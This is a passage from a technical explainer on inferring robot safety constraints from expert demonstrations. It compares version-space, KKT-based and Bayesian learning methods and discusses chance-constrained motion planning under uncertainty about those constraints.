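If there could be two bands, the same observations show only whether each of the four heights is allowed. There might be an allowed gap at 4 metres, or a second forbidden band at 8. A learner that wrongly assumed one band would keep the drone out of the gap in the first case and let it enter the second band in the other, and would label both conclusions as guaranteed. The textbook page *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that people sometimes call Mitchell's approach unbiased because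 its only bias is the choice of which hypotheses to consider. In the drone example, the conclusions about other heights depend almost entirely on that choice.

Chou and colleagues prove more generally that both guarantees hold if the learner allows for at least as many boxes as the true forbidden set needs, though the guaranteed sets may be small. With too few boxes, neither guarantee holds. When they don't know the number, they start with one box and add more until some arrangement fits the demonstrations. This finds the fewest boxes that explain the data, but the true constraint may need more, since part of it may lie where no demonstration came near, and the existing data can't rule this out. A user who knows an upper limit on the number of boxes, even a loose one, can use that instead and keep both guarantees.

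In one test, the forbidden region was U-shaped and needed three boxes to represent it. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the method wrongly labelled some allowed space as guaranteed unsafe. After the third demonstration, the method had to add another box, and the error disappeared.

The approach also worked in problems with too many dimensions for a grid. One problem had six dimensions, with limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's gripper. With seven optimal, computer-generated demonstrations, every guaranteed label was correct. With five imperfect demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality, the method forbade slightly more than the true constraint did. For a simulated quadrotor, the method recovered the limits on three rates of rotation exactly from two demonstrations.

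The researchers chose these demonstrations to be informative, so the small numbers are less impressive than they look. When they repeated the U-shape test with 35 random start and goal pairs, the labels were about as accurate, but the guaranteed sets grew more slowly. Many of the random trips never came near the U.

### Testing candidates with the KKT conditions

Sampling lower-cost trajectories can be slow. In a 2019 experiment with a robot arm pushing a block, it took two hours per demonstration. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids sampling by checking each candidate directly against the demonstrations. It uses the KKT conditions, as Zhang and colleagues do, but as a strict test rather than an approximate training target.

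A path that minimises length behaves like a rubber band stretched between two pins, which is straight wherever nothing touches it and bends only where an object pushes against it. A bend in the expert's path therefore means that something was in the way at that point, so a candidate forbidden set passes the check only if it has an edge there, facing in the right direction.

For a demonstration $\xi$ with states $x_t$ and task cost $C(\xi)$, a candidate $\theta$ passes if there are multipliers $\lambda_t$ that satisfy three conditions:

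1. The demonstration stays out of the forbidden set, so $g(x_t,\theta)\le 0$ at every step.
2. The constraint pushes only where the demonstration touches its boundary, so $\lambda_t \ge 0$ and $\lambda_t\, g(x_t,\theta)=0$.
3. The pushes cancel the pull towards lower cost:

$$\nabla C(\xi) + \sum_t \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t,\theta) + (\text{terms for the known constraints}) = 0 .$$

The solver searches for $\theta$ and the multipliers together, using yes-or-no variables to record whether the constraint is active at each step. To test whether a point is safe, Chou and colleagues add the requirement that it be forbidden. If no candidate constraint then fits the demonstrations, the point is guaranteed safe. They test whether it is guaranteed unsafe in the same way, but require the point to be allowed. If some candidates fit in both tests, the point is labeled "unsure".

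The expert's path now only has to be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved it. This is a more realistic assumption about people. Someone who walks around the left side of a building when the right side is shorter may still take the best path on the left.

Chou and colleagues prove that locally optimal demonstrations can never reveal more of the forbidden set than globally optimal ones with all their lower-cost alternatives. In one example, a whole area was guaranteed unsafe under global optimality, but none of it was under local optimality, because an infinitely thin wall would have been enough to stop the expert from improving the path by small changes. On the map, if no series of small changes to route B leads to a lower-cost path through a, all four candidates remain possible under local optimality.

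In practice, the KKT method often learned more than sampling, because sampling finds only a fraction of the lower-cost trajectories. In one experiment, a robot bartender had to keep a drink level, avoid the furniture and stay out of a customer's personal space. The constraint had 15 unknown parameters. From five imperfect human demonstrations, the KKT method fully recovered the allowed and forbidden sets, and solving for the parameters took 17.2 seconds on a laptop. The 2019 method did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits.

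A quadrotor experiment had 23 unknown parameters, including the positions of two buildings and limits on tilt and control effort. With six computer-generated demonstrations, the solver took 19.4 seconds. It started with a single box for the buildings and added a second because no candidate with one box fit the demonstrations. Checking whether one point was guaranteed safe or unsafe took about 27 seconds on average, which is slow for a planner that has to check many points. The researchers therefore extracted whole safe regions in advance and gave those to the planner.

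The KKT method can also handle some uncertainty about what the expert wanted, by treating the weights in the cost function as further unknowns. How much this uncertainty weakens the results depends less on the number of weights than on the behaviour they can explain. In one test, 20 unknown weights did not weaken the results, because all of them had to be positive and every version of the cost penalised movement. Another test had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the expert might have wanted a long path. A detour was therefore no longer evidence of an obstacle, and the method could not certify any region as safe or unsafe.

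### When the version space is empty or too cautious

A single mistake by the expert can eliminate every candidate. Suppose the expert takes route B on Monday and route C by mistake on Tuesday. If the learner assumes both trips were optimal, Tuesday's trip implies that the two shorter routes, A and B, each contain a forbidden cell. But Monday's trip shows that every cell on route B is allowed, so no forbidden set fits both trips.

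An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. If Tuesday's trip were the only one on record, the learner would conclude that a and b were both forbidden, and no data would contradict that conclusion.

Researchers have tried several ways to tolerate mistakes. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended version-space learning to ambiguous and inconsistent data by intersecting version spaces. For constraints, the 2018 method can allow a margin for imperfect experts, and the 2019 method can look for a forbidden set that explains as many of the lower-cost trajectories as possible. After Monday and Tuesday, the 2019 method would drop the claim that B breaks a rule and conclude that only a is forbidden.

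When demonstrations are imperfect, the 2020 method can minimise how far they violate the KKT conditions, as it did with the bartender's. The sets it found in such cases still tended to be conservative, but Chou and colleagues say they can't easily guarantee this, because nobody knows in general how a demonstration's loss of performance relates to how far it violates the conditions.

Even with perfect demonstrations, the guaranteed-safe set may be useless for planning. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, show how to compute the whole version space when the forbidden set is a union of boxes. Their algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values that all pass the KKT test, removes it, and repeats until no such values are left, which they prove takes a finite number of rounds. But they point out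 that the resulting guaranteed-safe set "can be tiny or disconnected", and they consider it impossible in most realistic situations to satisfy every constraint that fits. For a robot arm in a cluttered home, doing so would require demonstrations that press up against every obstacle.

The map has this problem once route B closes. The start and the goal are both guaranteed safe, but every remaining path between them goes through a or c. An agent that requires a guarantee has to stay where it is, just like one that forbids everything undemonstrated. But it knows that a is certainly forbidden and c only possibly so, so it has a reason to prefer route C if it has to take a risk. The planner in the same paper accepts some risk of this kind.

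The risk depends on how likely {a, c} is compared with {a}, and a version space doesn't include that information. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, keep the KKT conditions but replace the fixed shapes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It estimates the constraint and the uncertainty of that estimate at each point, and they use this uncertainty to decide where to request the next demonstration.

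## Keeping a probability distribution over constraints

A version space doesn't show which of its constraints are more probable, and one mistake by the expert can empty it. Bayesian methods avoid both problems by giving each constraint a probability.

They start with a prior $P(F)$, the probability that the forbidden set is $F$ before any demonstrations. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood $P(D \mid F)$, the probability that the expert would have produced the demonstrations $D$ if $F$ were forbidden. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior:

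$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid F)\,P(F)}{\sum_{F'} P(D \mid F')\,P(F')} .$$

To find the probability that a single cell is forbidden, we add up the posterior probabilities of all the sets that contain it.

The version space is a special case. If the likelihood is the same for every set that fits the demonstrations and zero for every other set, a uniform prior gives each member of the version space the same posterior probability. To distinguish more finely between sets, the learner needs a model of how often the expert acts suboptimally, such as Scobee and Sastry's noisy expert model.

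### The three routes after one trip and after two

Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four forbidden sets that leave cell b open. With $\beta = 1$, one or two trips along route B lead to these posteriors:

| Forbidden set | Likelihood of one trip | Posterior after one trip | Posterior after two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| {c} | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
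| {a} | 0.982 | 0.442 | 0.484 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0.450 | 0.502 |

Adding the rows that contain a gives the probability that a is forbidden, which is 0.89 after one trip and 0.99 after two. For c, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51.

The trips are strong evidence that a is forbidden, because the expert would usually have taken the shortcut instead of B if it were open. The expert would rarely take the 10-step route through c even if it were open, so forbidding c makes the choice of B only about 1.02 times as probable. At that rate, it would take 163 trips along B to raise the probability that c is forbidden to 95%.

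The posterior also copes with the expert who takes B on Monday and C by mistake on Tuesday, a case that left the version space empty. A noisy expert occasionally takes a long route, so the learner concludes that c is allowed and that a is forbidden with a probability of 0.99. A method that learns a single constraint doesn't allow for such mistakes unless it is designed to. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that, given suboptimal demonstrations, its method would learn different constraints that make those demonstrations optimal.

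This tolerance covers wasted steps but not violations. With hard constraints, a single careless trip through a cell still rules it out as forbidden, regardless of the other demonstrations. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) uses a similar rule, in which a program queries whether particular combinations of values are valid. When a combination breaks a candidate constraint, an answer of "invalid" makes the candidate more probable, while a single answer of "valid" sets its probability to zero. That makes sense when the answers are always right, but human demonstrators are sometimes careless.

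### Sampling forbidden sets

Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL) relaxes this rule. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a probability distribution over constraints, using a method that can account for suboptimal demonstrations. The method learns both the set of forbidden states and a penalty $w$ for entering them. Because the penalty is finite, a violation is improbable rather than impossible.

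Suppose the penalty on the map is 5, and the expert takes route B twice and A once. With a forbidden, A is worth −9 instead of −4, so the expert would still take it about 5% of the time. The three trips are about 3.3 times as probable if only a is forbidden as if nothing is, so the careless trip along A weakens the evidence that a is forbidden but doesn't cancel it.

BICRL works out the likelihood one action at a time:

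$$P(D \mid F, w) \propto \prod_{(s,a)\in D} e^{\,Q_{F,w}(s,a) - V_{F,w}(s)}, \qquad V_{F,w}(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{\,Q_{F,w}(s,a')} .$$

Here $Q_{F,w}(s,a)$ is the expert's expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus penalties. Each action contributes its own factor to the likelihood, so the method can learn from partial recordings, or even from separate state-action pairs. It also works when outcomes are random. If a robot on a wet floor slides into a forbidden cell, the likelihood depends on how sensible its action was given the chance of sliding, not just on where it ended up.

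The number of possible forbidden sets doubles with every cell, so the sum in Bayes' rule is out of reach on all but the smallest maps. BICRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which wanders among the candidates and spends more time on the probable ones:

1. Start with a random forbidden set and penalty.
2. Propose a small change, either by switching one state between forbidden and allowed or by shifting the penalty slightly.
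3. Solve the decision problem again under the proposed constraint to get new Q-values.
4. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations. Accept the proposal if the likelihood is at least as high as before. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Record the current forbidden set and penalty, then return to step 2.

If the prior isn't uniform, step 4 compares likelihood times prior instead.

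On the map with hard constraints and one trip along B, if the current set is {a}, the method always accepts a proposal to add c, because that raises the likelihood from 0.982 to 1. From the same set, it accepts a proposal to remove a only 12% of the time. Over a long run, about 89% of the recorded sets contain a and 50% contain c, which matches the direct calculation.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BICRL as using the posterior from each run as the prior for the next. This is correct if every run brings new demonstrations. Reusing the same demonstrations would count the evidence twice, and a single trip along B would then make the learner 99% sure about a instead of 89%.

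Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which made its policies safer. They also propose using the posterior for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask the expert next. On the map, the learner would ask about c rather than a, because c's probability is close to 50%.

Step 3 takes the most computation, because the method has to solve a whole planning problem to test a change to a single cell. Hierarchical BICRL reduces the work by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining the results. A grid of 100 cells has about $10^{30}$ possible forbidden sets, but four blocks of 25 cells have only about 134 million in total. The drawback is that separate estimates can't express that a forbidden cell is in one block or another, which is all we can infer if the expert avoided a shortcut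 that runs through two blocks.

### Approximating the posterior with a neural network

BICRL needs a manageable number of states, and Liu and colleagues' survey lists extending it to continuous spaces as an open problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses variational ICRL (VICRL). Variational methods search a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior.

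VICRL describes how permissible each action is in each state by a number $\phi$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A neural network takes the state and action as input and outputs the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of a Beta distribution over $\phi$, so the method doesn't need a separate entry for every state. Here $\beta$ is not the expert's rationality. The mean of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given mean, larger parameters make the distribution narrower. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, so a network that scores each action with a single number would give 0.5 in both cases, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.05.

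Like other ICRL methods, VICRL updates a policy and the constraint in turn. The constraint update adjusts the network to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid \phi)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi \mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

The first term favors constraints that make the demonstrations likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution $q$ and a prior $p$, which is also a Beta distribution. Like the sparsity penalty of Anwar and colleagues, this divergence affects how much the constraint forbids, but it also affects how spread out the distribution is.

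In exact Bayesian inference, a state keeps its prior probability if the evidence gives no information about it. VICRL doesn't guarantee this because, to make training practical, it sums the divergence from the prior only over the states and actions in its training data. For other states and actions, its output depends on extrapolation, as with the network of Anwar and colleagues, so it could give cell c a narrow distribution around 0.9 without any supporting evidence.

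VICRL's benchmark is also a limited test of this kind of uncertainty. It includes five simulated robots, each limited in how far it may move in one direction, and driving tasks based on recorded highway traffic, with constraints on speed and distance. In the robot tasks, the researchers deliberately put the forbidden region where an unconstrained robot would earn the most reward, so an expert that stays away from it provides strong evidence of the constraint, as with cell a. The robot tasks have no counterpart to cell c, which the expert would have avoided even without a constraint.

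The benchmark measures how often the learned policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before the first violation. Neither measure directly tests the width of the learned distributions, so a method with good average estimates could do well even if its uncertainty estimates were meaningless.

### Ranking trajectories instead of solving the task again

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) keeps the sampling but removes the computationally demanding step. Its method, PBICRL, starts with demonstrations that a person has sorted by quality into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and looks for constraints that would explain the ranking. The likelihood compares recorded trajectories with each other instead of with every trajectory the expert could have taken, so the learner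 only has to add up rewards.

If a person prefers trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m} + e^{\beta \bar r_j}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step, including any penalties, and $\beta$ controls how reliably people prefer the trajectory with more reward. With $m = 0$, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. Papadimitriou and Brown added the margin $m$ because the standard model doesn't capture how much better one trajectory is than another. A larger margin requires a larger difference in reward to explain the same preference, which helps the method distinguish hitting a pedestrian from brushing against a branch.

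PBICRL describes the environment by features, such as whether the robot is in a particular region. Each feature has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint, and a penalty weight. PBICRL picks a feature at random, then either switches that feature's variable or adds random noise to its weight. It accepts or rejects the change by the same rule as BICRL.

In one test, a point moved across a plane with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. The method was given the reward for approaching the target and the amount deducted for each step, and it inferred the two regions' penalties from the ranked groups. The researchers also tested it on a simulated robot arm and two simulated running robots. Overall, they report that it inferred constraints of differing severity more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with.

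Rankings can provide evidence about places that safe experts avoid. If someone records a trip along route C and ranks it below a trip along B, the learner has a reason to suspect that c is forbidden. With $\beta = 1$, no margin and a penalty of 5, that ranking has a probability of 0.62 if c is forbidden and 0.5 if it is open. However, somebody has to produce the bad trajectory, at least in a simulator, and know that it is bad.

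Averaging rewards can also mislead the learner. Every step on the map has a reward of −1, so all three routes average −1 per step before penalties, whatever their length. If the user ranked C below B only because C takes longer, PBICRL would treat the ranking as evidence that c is forbidden.

### What a single estimate leaves out

Many methods compute a posterior and then reduce it to one constraint. PBICRL returns only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable combination it found. BICRL can return either the MAP estimate or the posterior mean. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods tend to approximate the posterior with a convenient family of distributions and then return its mean. Their method instead takes a desired confidence level as input and makes the constraint strict enough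 to meet it.

On the map, the most probable set after one trip is {a, c}, with a probability of 0.450, followed by {a}, with 0.442. A planner given only {a, c} would treat a and c as equally forbidden, although there is strong evidence that a is forbidden and almost none that c is.

The mean preserves that difference but loses the connections between cells. In Chou and colleagues' 5-by-5 grid test, three possible forbidden sets remained, each containing at least one of the same two cells. If the three sets are equally probable, each cell is forbidden with a probability of 2/3. A planner that treated these probabilities as independent would calculate a 1-in-9 chance that both cells were allowed, when the true chance is zero. VICRL has the same weakness even before averaging, because it gives each state and action its own distribution.

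| Method | Work needed to update the estimate | Suitable problems | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICRL | Solve the decision problem for each proposal | Discrete states | None in principle, if the planner keeps the samples |
| Hierarchical BICRL | Solve smaller problems in parts of the environment | Larger discrete spaces | Connections between the parts |
| VICRL | Train a policy and a neural network in turn | Continuous states and actions | Connections between states |
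| PBICRL | Add up rewards along recorded trajectories | Continuous spaces, with ranked trajectories and usually known features | All but the most probable constraint |

BICRL's samples are the most useful of these outputs for a planner. Given a thousand sampled forbidden sets, the planner can count how many a proposed path would violate. The result reflects correlations between cells, which are lost if the planner averages the samples first.

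### Choosing a prior

The prior makes little difference to conclusions about a, but a lot to conclusions about c. The table shows what happens if the prior probability that a cell is forbidden is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, while the other cell's prior stays at 0.5:

| Cell | Prior | After 1 trip along B | After 2 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
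| a | 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Learners with very different priors nearly agree about a after two trips, but still disagree about c after a hundred. A learner with the wrong value of $\beta$ can become confident without justification.

BICRL starts from an uninformative prior, according to Liu and colleagues' survey. The obvious choice, a uniform prior over forbidden sets, isn't neutral because it forbids each cell independently with probability 1/2. Under this prior, a path through ten cells the learner knows nothing about has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of being safe, and a grid of 100 cells almost certainly has at least 30 forbidden ones. Scobee and Sastry point out that finding the most probable constraint under a uniform prior is the same as maximising the likelihood, which favours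 forbidding everything the expert didn't visit.

If forbidden cells are rare, the prior should reflect that. Suppose each cell is forbidden with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The ten-cell path then has a 35% chance of being safe. To find the most probable set, the learner adds a cell only if that raises the log-likelihood by more than $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. Each trip along B adds about 2.1 to the gain from forbidding a and 0.018 to the gain from forbidding c, so the learner would forbid a after two trips and c after 122. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, this test depends on the number of demonstrations.

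Independence between cells is a strong assumption, because forbidden cells often come in clumps. A wall, for example, is more likely to continue into the next cell than to stop at a cell boundary. The Gaussian process that Qiu and colleagues use can encode the expectation that nearby points have similar constraint values. Other priors favour rules with a particular structure. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues infer formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about order and time. Such a formula could express a rule like "turn off the power before opening the panel", which a list of forbidden cells cannot capture unless the state records what has already happened.

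People often know something about the task. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which infers rewards with much the same sampling approach, notes that a prior can include such knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator. A prior can also come from data. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* uses a machine-learning model to set the probability of each candidate constraint before the questions start. For cell c, a reasonable starting point would be the proportion of similar corridors that were closed in other buildings. The difficulty is deciding which corridors count as similar, since figures from offices may be badly wrong for a factory.

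*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) relies on the prior to address a related problem, in which the expert can see things the learner can't. The learner may then have to explore in ways the expert never needed to, so the demonstrations don't show how heavily to penalise that behaviour. The prior supplies the missing penalties, and the learner uses the resulting posterior to decide when exploring is worthwhile.

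The prior for c should reflect only how likely c is to be forbidden. The planner can account for the danger of an open lift shaft separately, by giving a violation a large penalty. Raising the prior because of that danger would distort the probability and make it less useful if the agent later has to choose between c and another doubtful cell.

A prior of exactly zero is a more serious mistake, because no evidence can raise it. If the learner considers only permanent closures but c is forbidden only at night, one daytime trip through c will lead it to treat the cell as always safe.

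## Planning that satisfies all or most of the plausible constraints

Once route B closes, the agent on the map can take route C or stay where it is, and it doesn't know whether the forbidden set is {a} or {a, c}. The most cautious response is robust planning, which means choosing a plan that satisfies every plausible constraint. If $\xi$ is a plan, $C(\xi)$ its cost and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of plausible constraints, the planner solves

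$$\min_{\xi} \; C(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi \text{ is safe under } \theta \text{ for every } \theta \in \mathcal{F} .$$

As with the guaranteed-safe set, such a plan can't violate the true constraint if $\mathcal{F}$ contains that constraint. But {a, c} forbids route C, so the planner finds no way to the goal.

### Why robust planning often finds no plan

Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of three doors is off limits, but not which one. Each door has a 2/3 chance of being allowed, yet a robust planner rejects all three, because for each door there is a plausible constraint that forbids it. Widening the class of constraints the learner considers protects against leaving out the true one, but it makes this problem worse, because extra candidates can only remove plans.

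If the expert is noisy, a Bayesian learner gives some probability to every forbidden set that leaves the demonstrated cells open, so somebody has to decide when a constraint is too improbable to count as plausible. After two trips along B, the sets that leave cell a open have a probability of 0.7% each. A 1% cut-off would remove them but keep {a} and {a, c}, so route C would still be unavailable.

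### Requiring safety with a stated probability

A chance constraint relaxes the requirement. The plan now has to be safe with at least a stated probability under the agent's belief $b$, which is its current probability distribution over constraints:

$$\Pr_{\theta \sim b}\big(\xi \text{ is safe under } \theta\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the risk the user accepts. If c is forbidden with probability 0.5, route C is safe with probability 0.5, so it fails a 90% safety requirement, just as it fails under robust planning. It would meet a 50% requirement. If the prior probability that c is forbidden were 0.05, the demonstrations would barely change it, and route C would meet the 90% requirement.

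This probability describes the agent's uncertainty about the rule, so it doesn't average out over repeated trips. If c is forbidden, every trip along C is a violation. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) imposes a similar requirement on robots whose movements are hard to predict, but takes the probability over planning problems drawn at random from some distribution. A 90% guarantee of that kind means that at least nine in ten problems should go well on average, which is different from being 90% sure that a plan obeys the rule.

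A chance constraint is also only one way to act on a belief. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019), which deals with rules in temporal logic, compares it with three other criteria. We can apply all four to the map after one trip along B by a noisy expert, when the probabilities are 0.450 for {a, c}, 0.442 for {a}, and 0.054 each for {c} and no forbidden cells:

- Satisfying the most likely constraint means obeying {a, c}, which leaves no route.
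- Maximum coverage means satisfying as many candidates as possible, whatever their probabilities. Routes A and C tie, because each satisfies two.
- Minimum regret weights the candidates by probability. Route C wins by 0.496 to 0.108.
- A chance constraint of 90% rejects both routes.

The paper describes minimum regret as the natural choice when the rules come from demonstrations. On the map it's clearly better than maximum coverage, which treats a cell that is almost certainly forbidden the same as one that may well be fine. But minimum regret always picks a plan, even when the best one has only a 50% chance of being safe, so an agent that is allowed to give up the task also needs a threshold for how safe a plan must be.

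### Why the planner needs whole constraints

Suppose a path crosses ten doubtful cells, each forbidden with probability 0.05. If the cells are independent, the path is safe with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If one rule covers all ten, so that they are either all forbidden or all allowed, the probability is 95%. If at most one of them can be forbidden, as when there is a single hazard in an unknown location, it is 50%.

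Each cell has the same probability in all three cases, so a map of cell-by-cell probabilities can't distinguish them. A planner that checked each cell against a 90% requirement would accept the path in every case, even when it had a 50% chance of breaking a rule. A planner that assumed the cells were independent would reject the path even when it was 95% safe.

A planner can avoid both errors by checking the path against each complete constraint in BICRL's samples and counting how many the path violates. If the ten cells are either all forbidden or all allowed, about 50 of a thousand samples will forbid all ten and the rest will forbid none, so the estimated probability that the path is safe is 95%.

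### Planning with a belief over obstacles

Chou and colleagues apply this reasoning to a continuous range of constraints in their uncertainty-aware planner. They assume that the forbidden set is a union of boxes, with a parameter for the position of each side.

That method repeatedly finds and removes the largest box in parameter space whose values would make the demonstrations locally optimal. A finite number of boxes is enough because, for each side of the constraint separately, a demonstration either fixes the side by pressing against it or limits how far it can extend.

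To get a belief over constraints, they treat the demonstrations as equally likely under every consistent constraint, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the consistent set. They mostly use a uniform prior over the parameters, but some places are still riskier than others. Suppose the demonstrations fix every side of an obstacle except the top, which could be anywhere from 1 to 3 metres high. A drone crossing at 2.5 metres has a 75% chance of clearing the obstacle, while one crossing at 1.5 metres has a 25% chance. Because a single unknown height determines the whole top, the chance at 2.5 metres stays at 75% however many points of the path lie above the obstacle. Treating ten such points as independent would give less than 6%.

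The planner then chooses a trajectory together with a set of non-overlapping parameter boxes $B_1,\dots,B_N$ inside the consistent set $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\min_{\xi,\,B_1,\dots,B_N} C(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi \text{ safe for all } \theta \in \bigcup_i B_i, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{Vol}(B_i) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal{F}) .$$

For the drone at 2.5 metres, one box covering heights from 1 to 2.5 metres is enough. Chou and colleagues prove that any solution meets the chance constraint under the belief. A solution may be suboptimal, because a few boxes can't always cover all the constraints that a trajectory satisfies.

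Instead of fixing $\varepsilon$, the user can ask for the trajectory most likely to satisfy the constraints under the belief, which amounts to the minimum-regret criterion. A third version minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. On the map, this ratio is $10/0.5 = 20$ for route C, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed-safe detour of 16 steps but not one of 24. The ratio equals the expected total cost if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and the agent can keep trying equally good alternatives. A violation therefore counts only as a wasted trip, which is reasonable if the agent might reach a locked door but not if it might fall down an open lift shaft.

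When a robot or constraint shape is too complicated for this optimisation, the method samples a finite number of constraints and looks for a path that violates few of them, without the guarantee. For robot arms, it estimates the probability that each short movement is safe and adds a penalty based on the logarithm of that probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this version compares paths as if the movements were independent, even though each sample is a whole constraint.

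As the robot moves, it reports which places are safe or unsafe. The method removes the constraints that conflict with these reports, rescales the belief and plans again. One observation can reduce uncertainty about distant places. In a test with a curved constraint, a collision on the right side of the map would have removed all the uncertainty on the left, because none of the shapes that explained the collision also forbade anything there.

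### Three tests of replanning

Chou and colleagues compared the method with both more cautious and more optimistic planners in three simulated tasks. The optimistic planners treat space that may be constrained as free until the robot finds otherwise.

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Uncertainty-aware planner | Comparison planner | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload | Constraint violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (enforces sampled constraints) | 9.10 |
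| Robot arm at a storage rack | Joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations or box shapes) | 143.31 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (guaranteed safe) | 5.51 |

In the first task, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. The method had to infer seven parameters, including a limit on control effort, from a single demonstration. A robust planner would have found no plan that reached the goal within the allowed 30 time steps and satisfied every plausible constraint, because flying over every possible obstacle might exceed the effort limit. The method planned a path over the obstacles anyway and prepared fallback plans in case the effort turned out to be too high.

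The comparison planner kept adding sampled constraints, enforcing all of them, until no plan could satisfy them all. It had more than twice as many violations as the uncertainty-aware planner, because the constraints it enforced depended on the order in which it sampled them. The uncertainty-aware planner can choose which constraints to give up.

The planner's first plan satisfied constraints that held 69.1% of the belief's probability, so it had a 31% chance of breaking the true constraint. Over 500,000 simulated runs, the number of violations closely followed the predicted distribution. But Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints in these runs from that same belief. The match confirms that the method calculates probabilities correctly, but it can't show whether a belief learned from demonstrations is right about the real world.

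The arm task did test a mistaken belief. The arm had to move from below a shelf to above it after two demonstrations, and the learner assumed a single box-shaped obstacle. The arm hit another box that wasn't in its model, and the contact sensor detected only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something. Since no single box could explain both this contact and the demonstrations, the method added a second box to the model, replanned and reached the goal. It did about as well with imperfect human demonstrations from virtual reality, using 7.78 radians of joint movement. The planner that used 18.24 radians had neither the demonstrations nor the assumption that obstacles are boxes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. The optimistic planner kept trying movements close to ones that had just failed, because it ignored the correlation between nearby movements.

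In the maze, five demonstrations showed that there were five obstacles but gave little information about their size. This time a guaranteed-safe route existed, but it took almost five times as much control effort. The optimistic planner wasted effort exploring a likely dead end, while the uncertainty-aware planner avoided it and took a shortcut through space that was probably free.

The quadrotor could do this without collisions because Chou and colleagues added two rules. It could enter a doubtful place only if its sensor, which had a range of two metres, would have a clear view of it first. It also had to be able to brake in time without entering any other doubtful space. The planned route might therefore turn out to be blocked, but the quadrotor could stop before it crashed. This seems to me the most useful of the three results, because it shows that a robot can sometimes avoid violations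 without all the drawbacks of robust planning.

### Learning the constraint as a Gaussian process

Boxes fit many shapes poorly, and each extra box makes the search much harder. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) replace the boxes with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*.

The method looks for points where the unknown constraint restricted the demonstrator's path. For each step of a demonstration, it checks whether the path could have been locally optimal with no unknown constraint acting there. If not, the step lies on the boundary of the forbidden set. The KKT conditions also show which way the boundary faces, and the method discards points where this direction is ambiguous. It then fits the Gaussian process so that the constraint function is zero at the remaining points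 and slopes in the inferred directions.

In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, which includes the correlations between them. The planner builds a tree of possible paths from the start. Before adding a point, it computes the probability that the constraint function is at or below zero at every point on the path so far, and rejects the point if that probability is too low.

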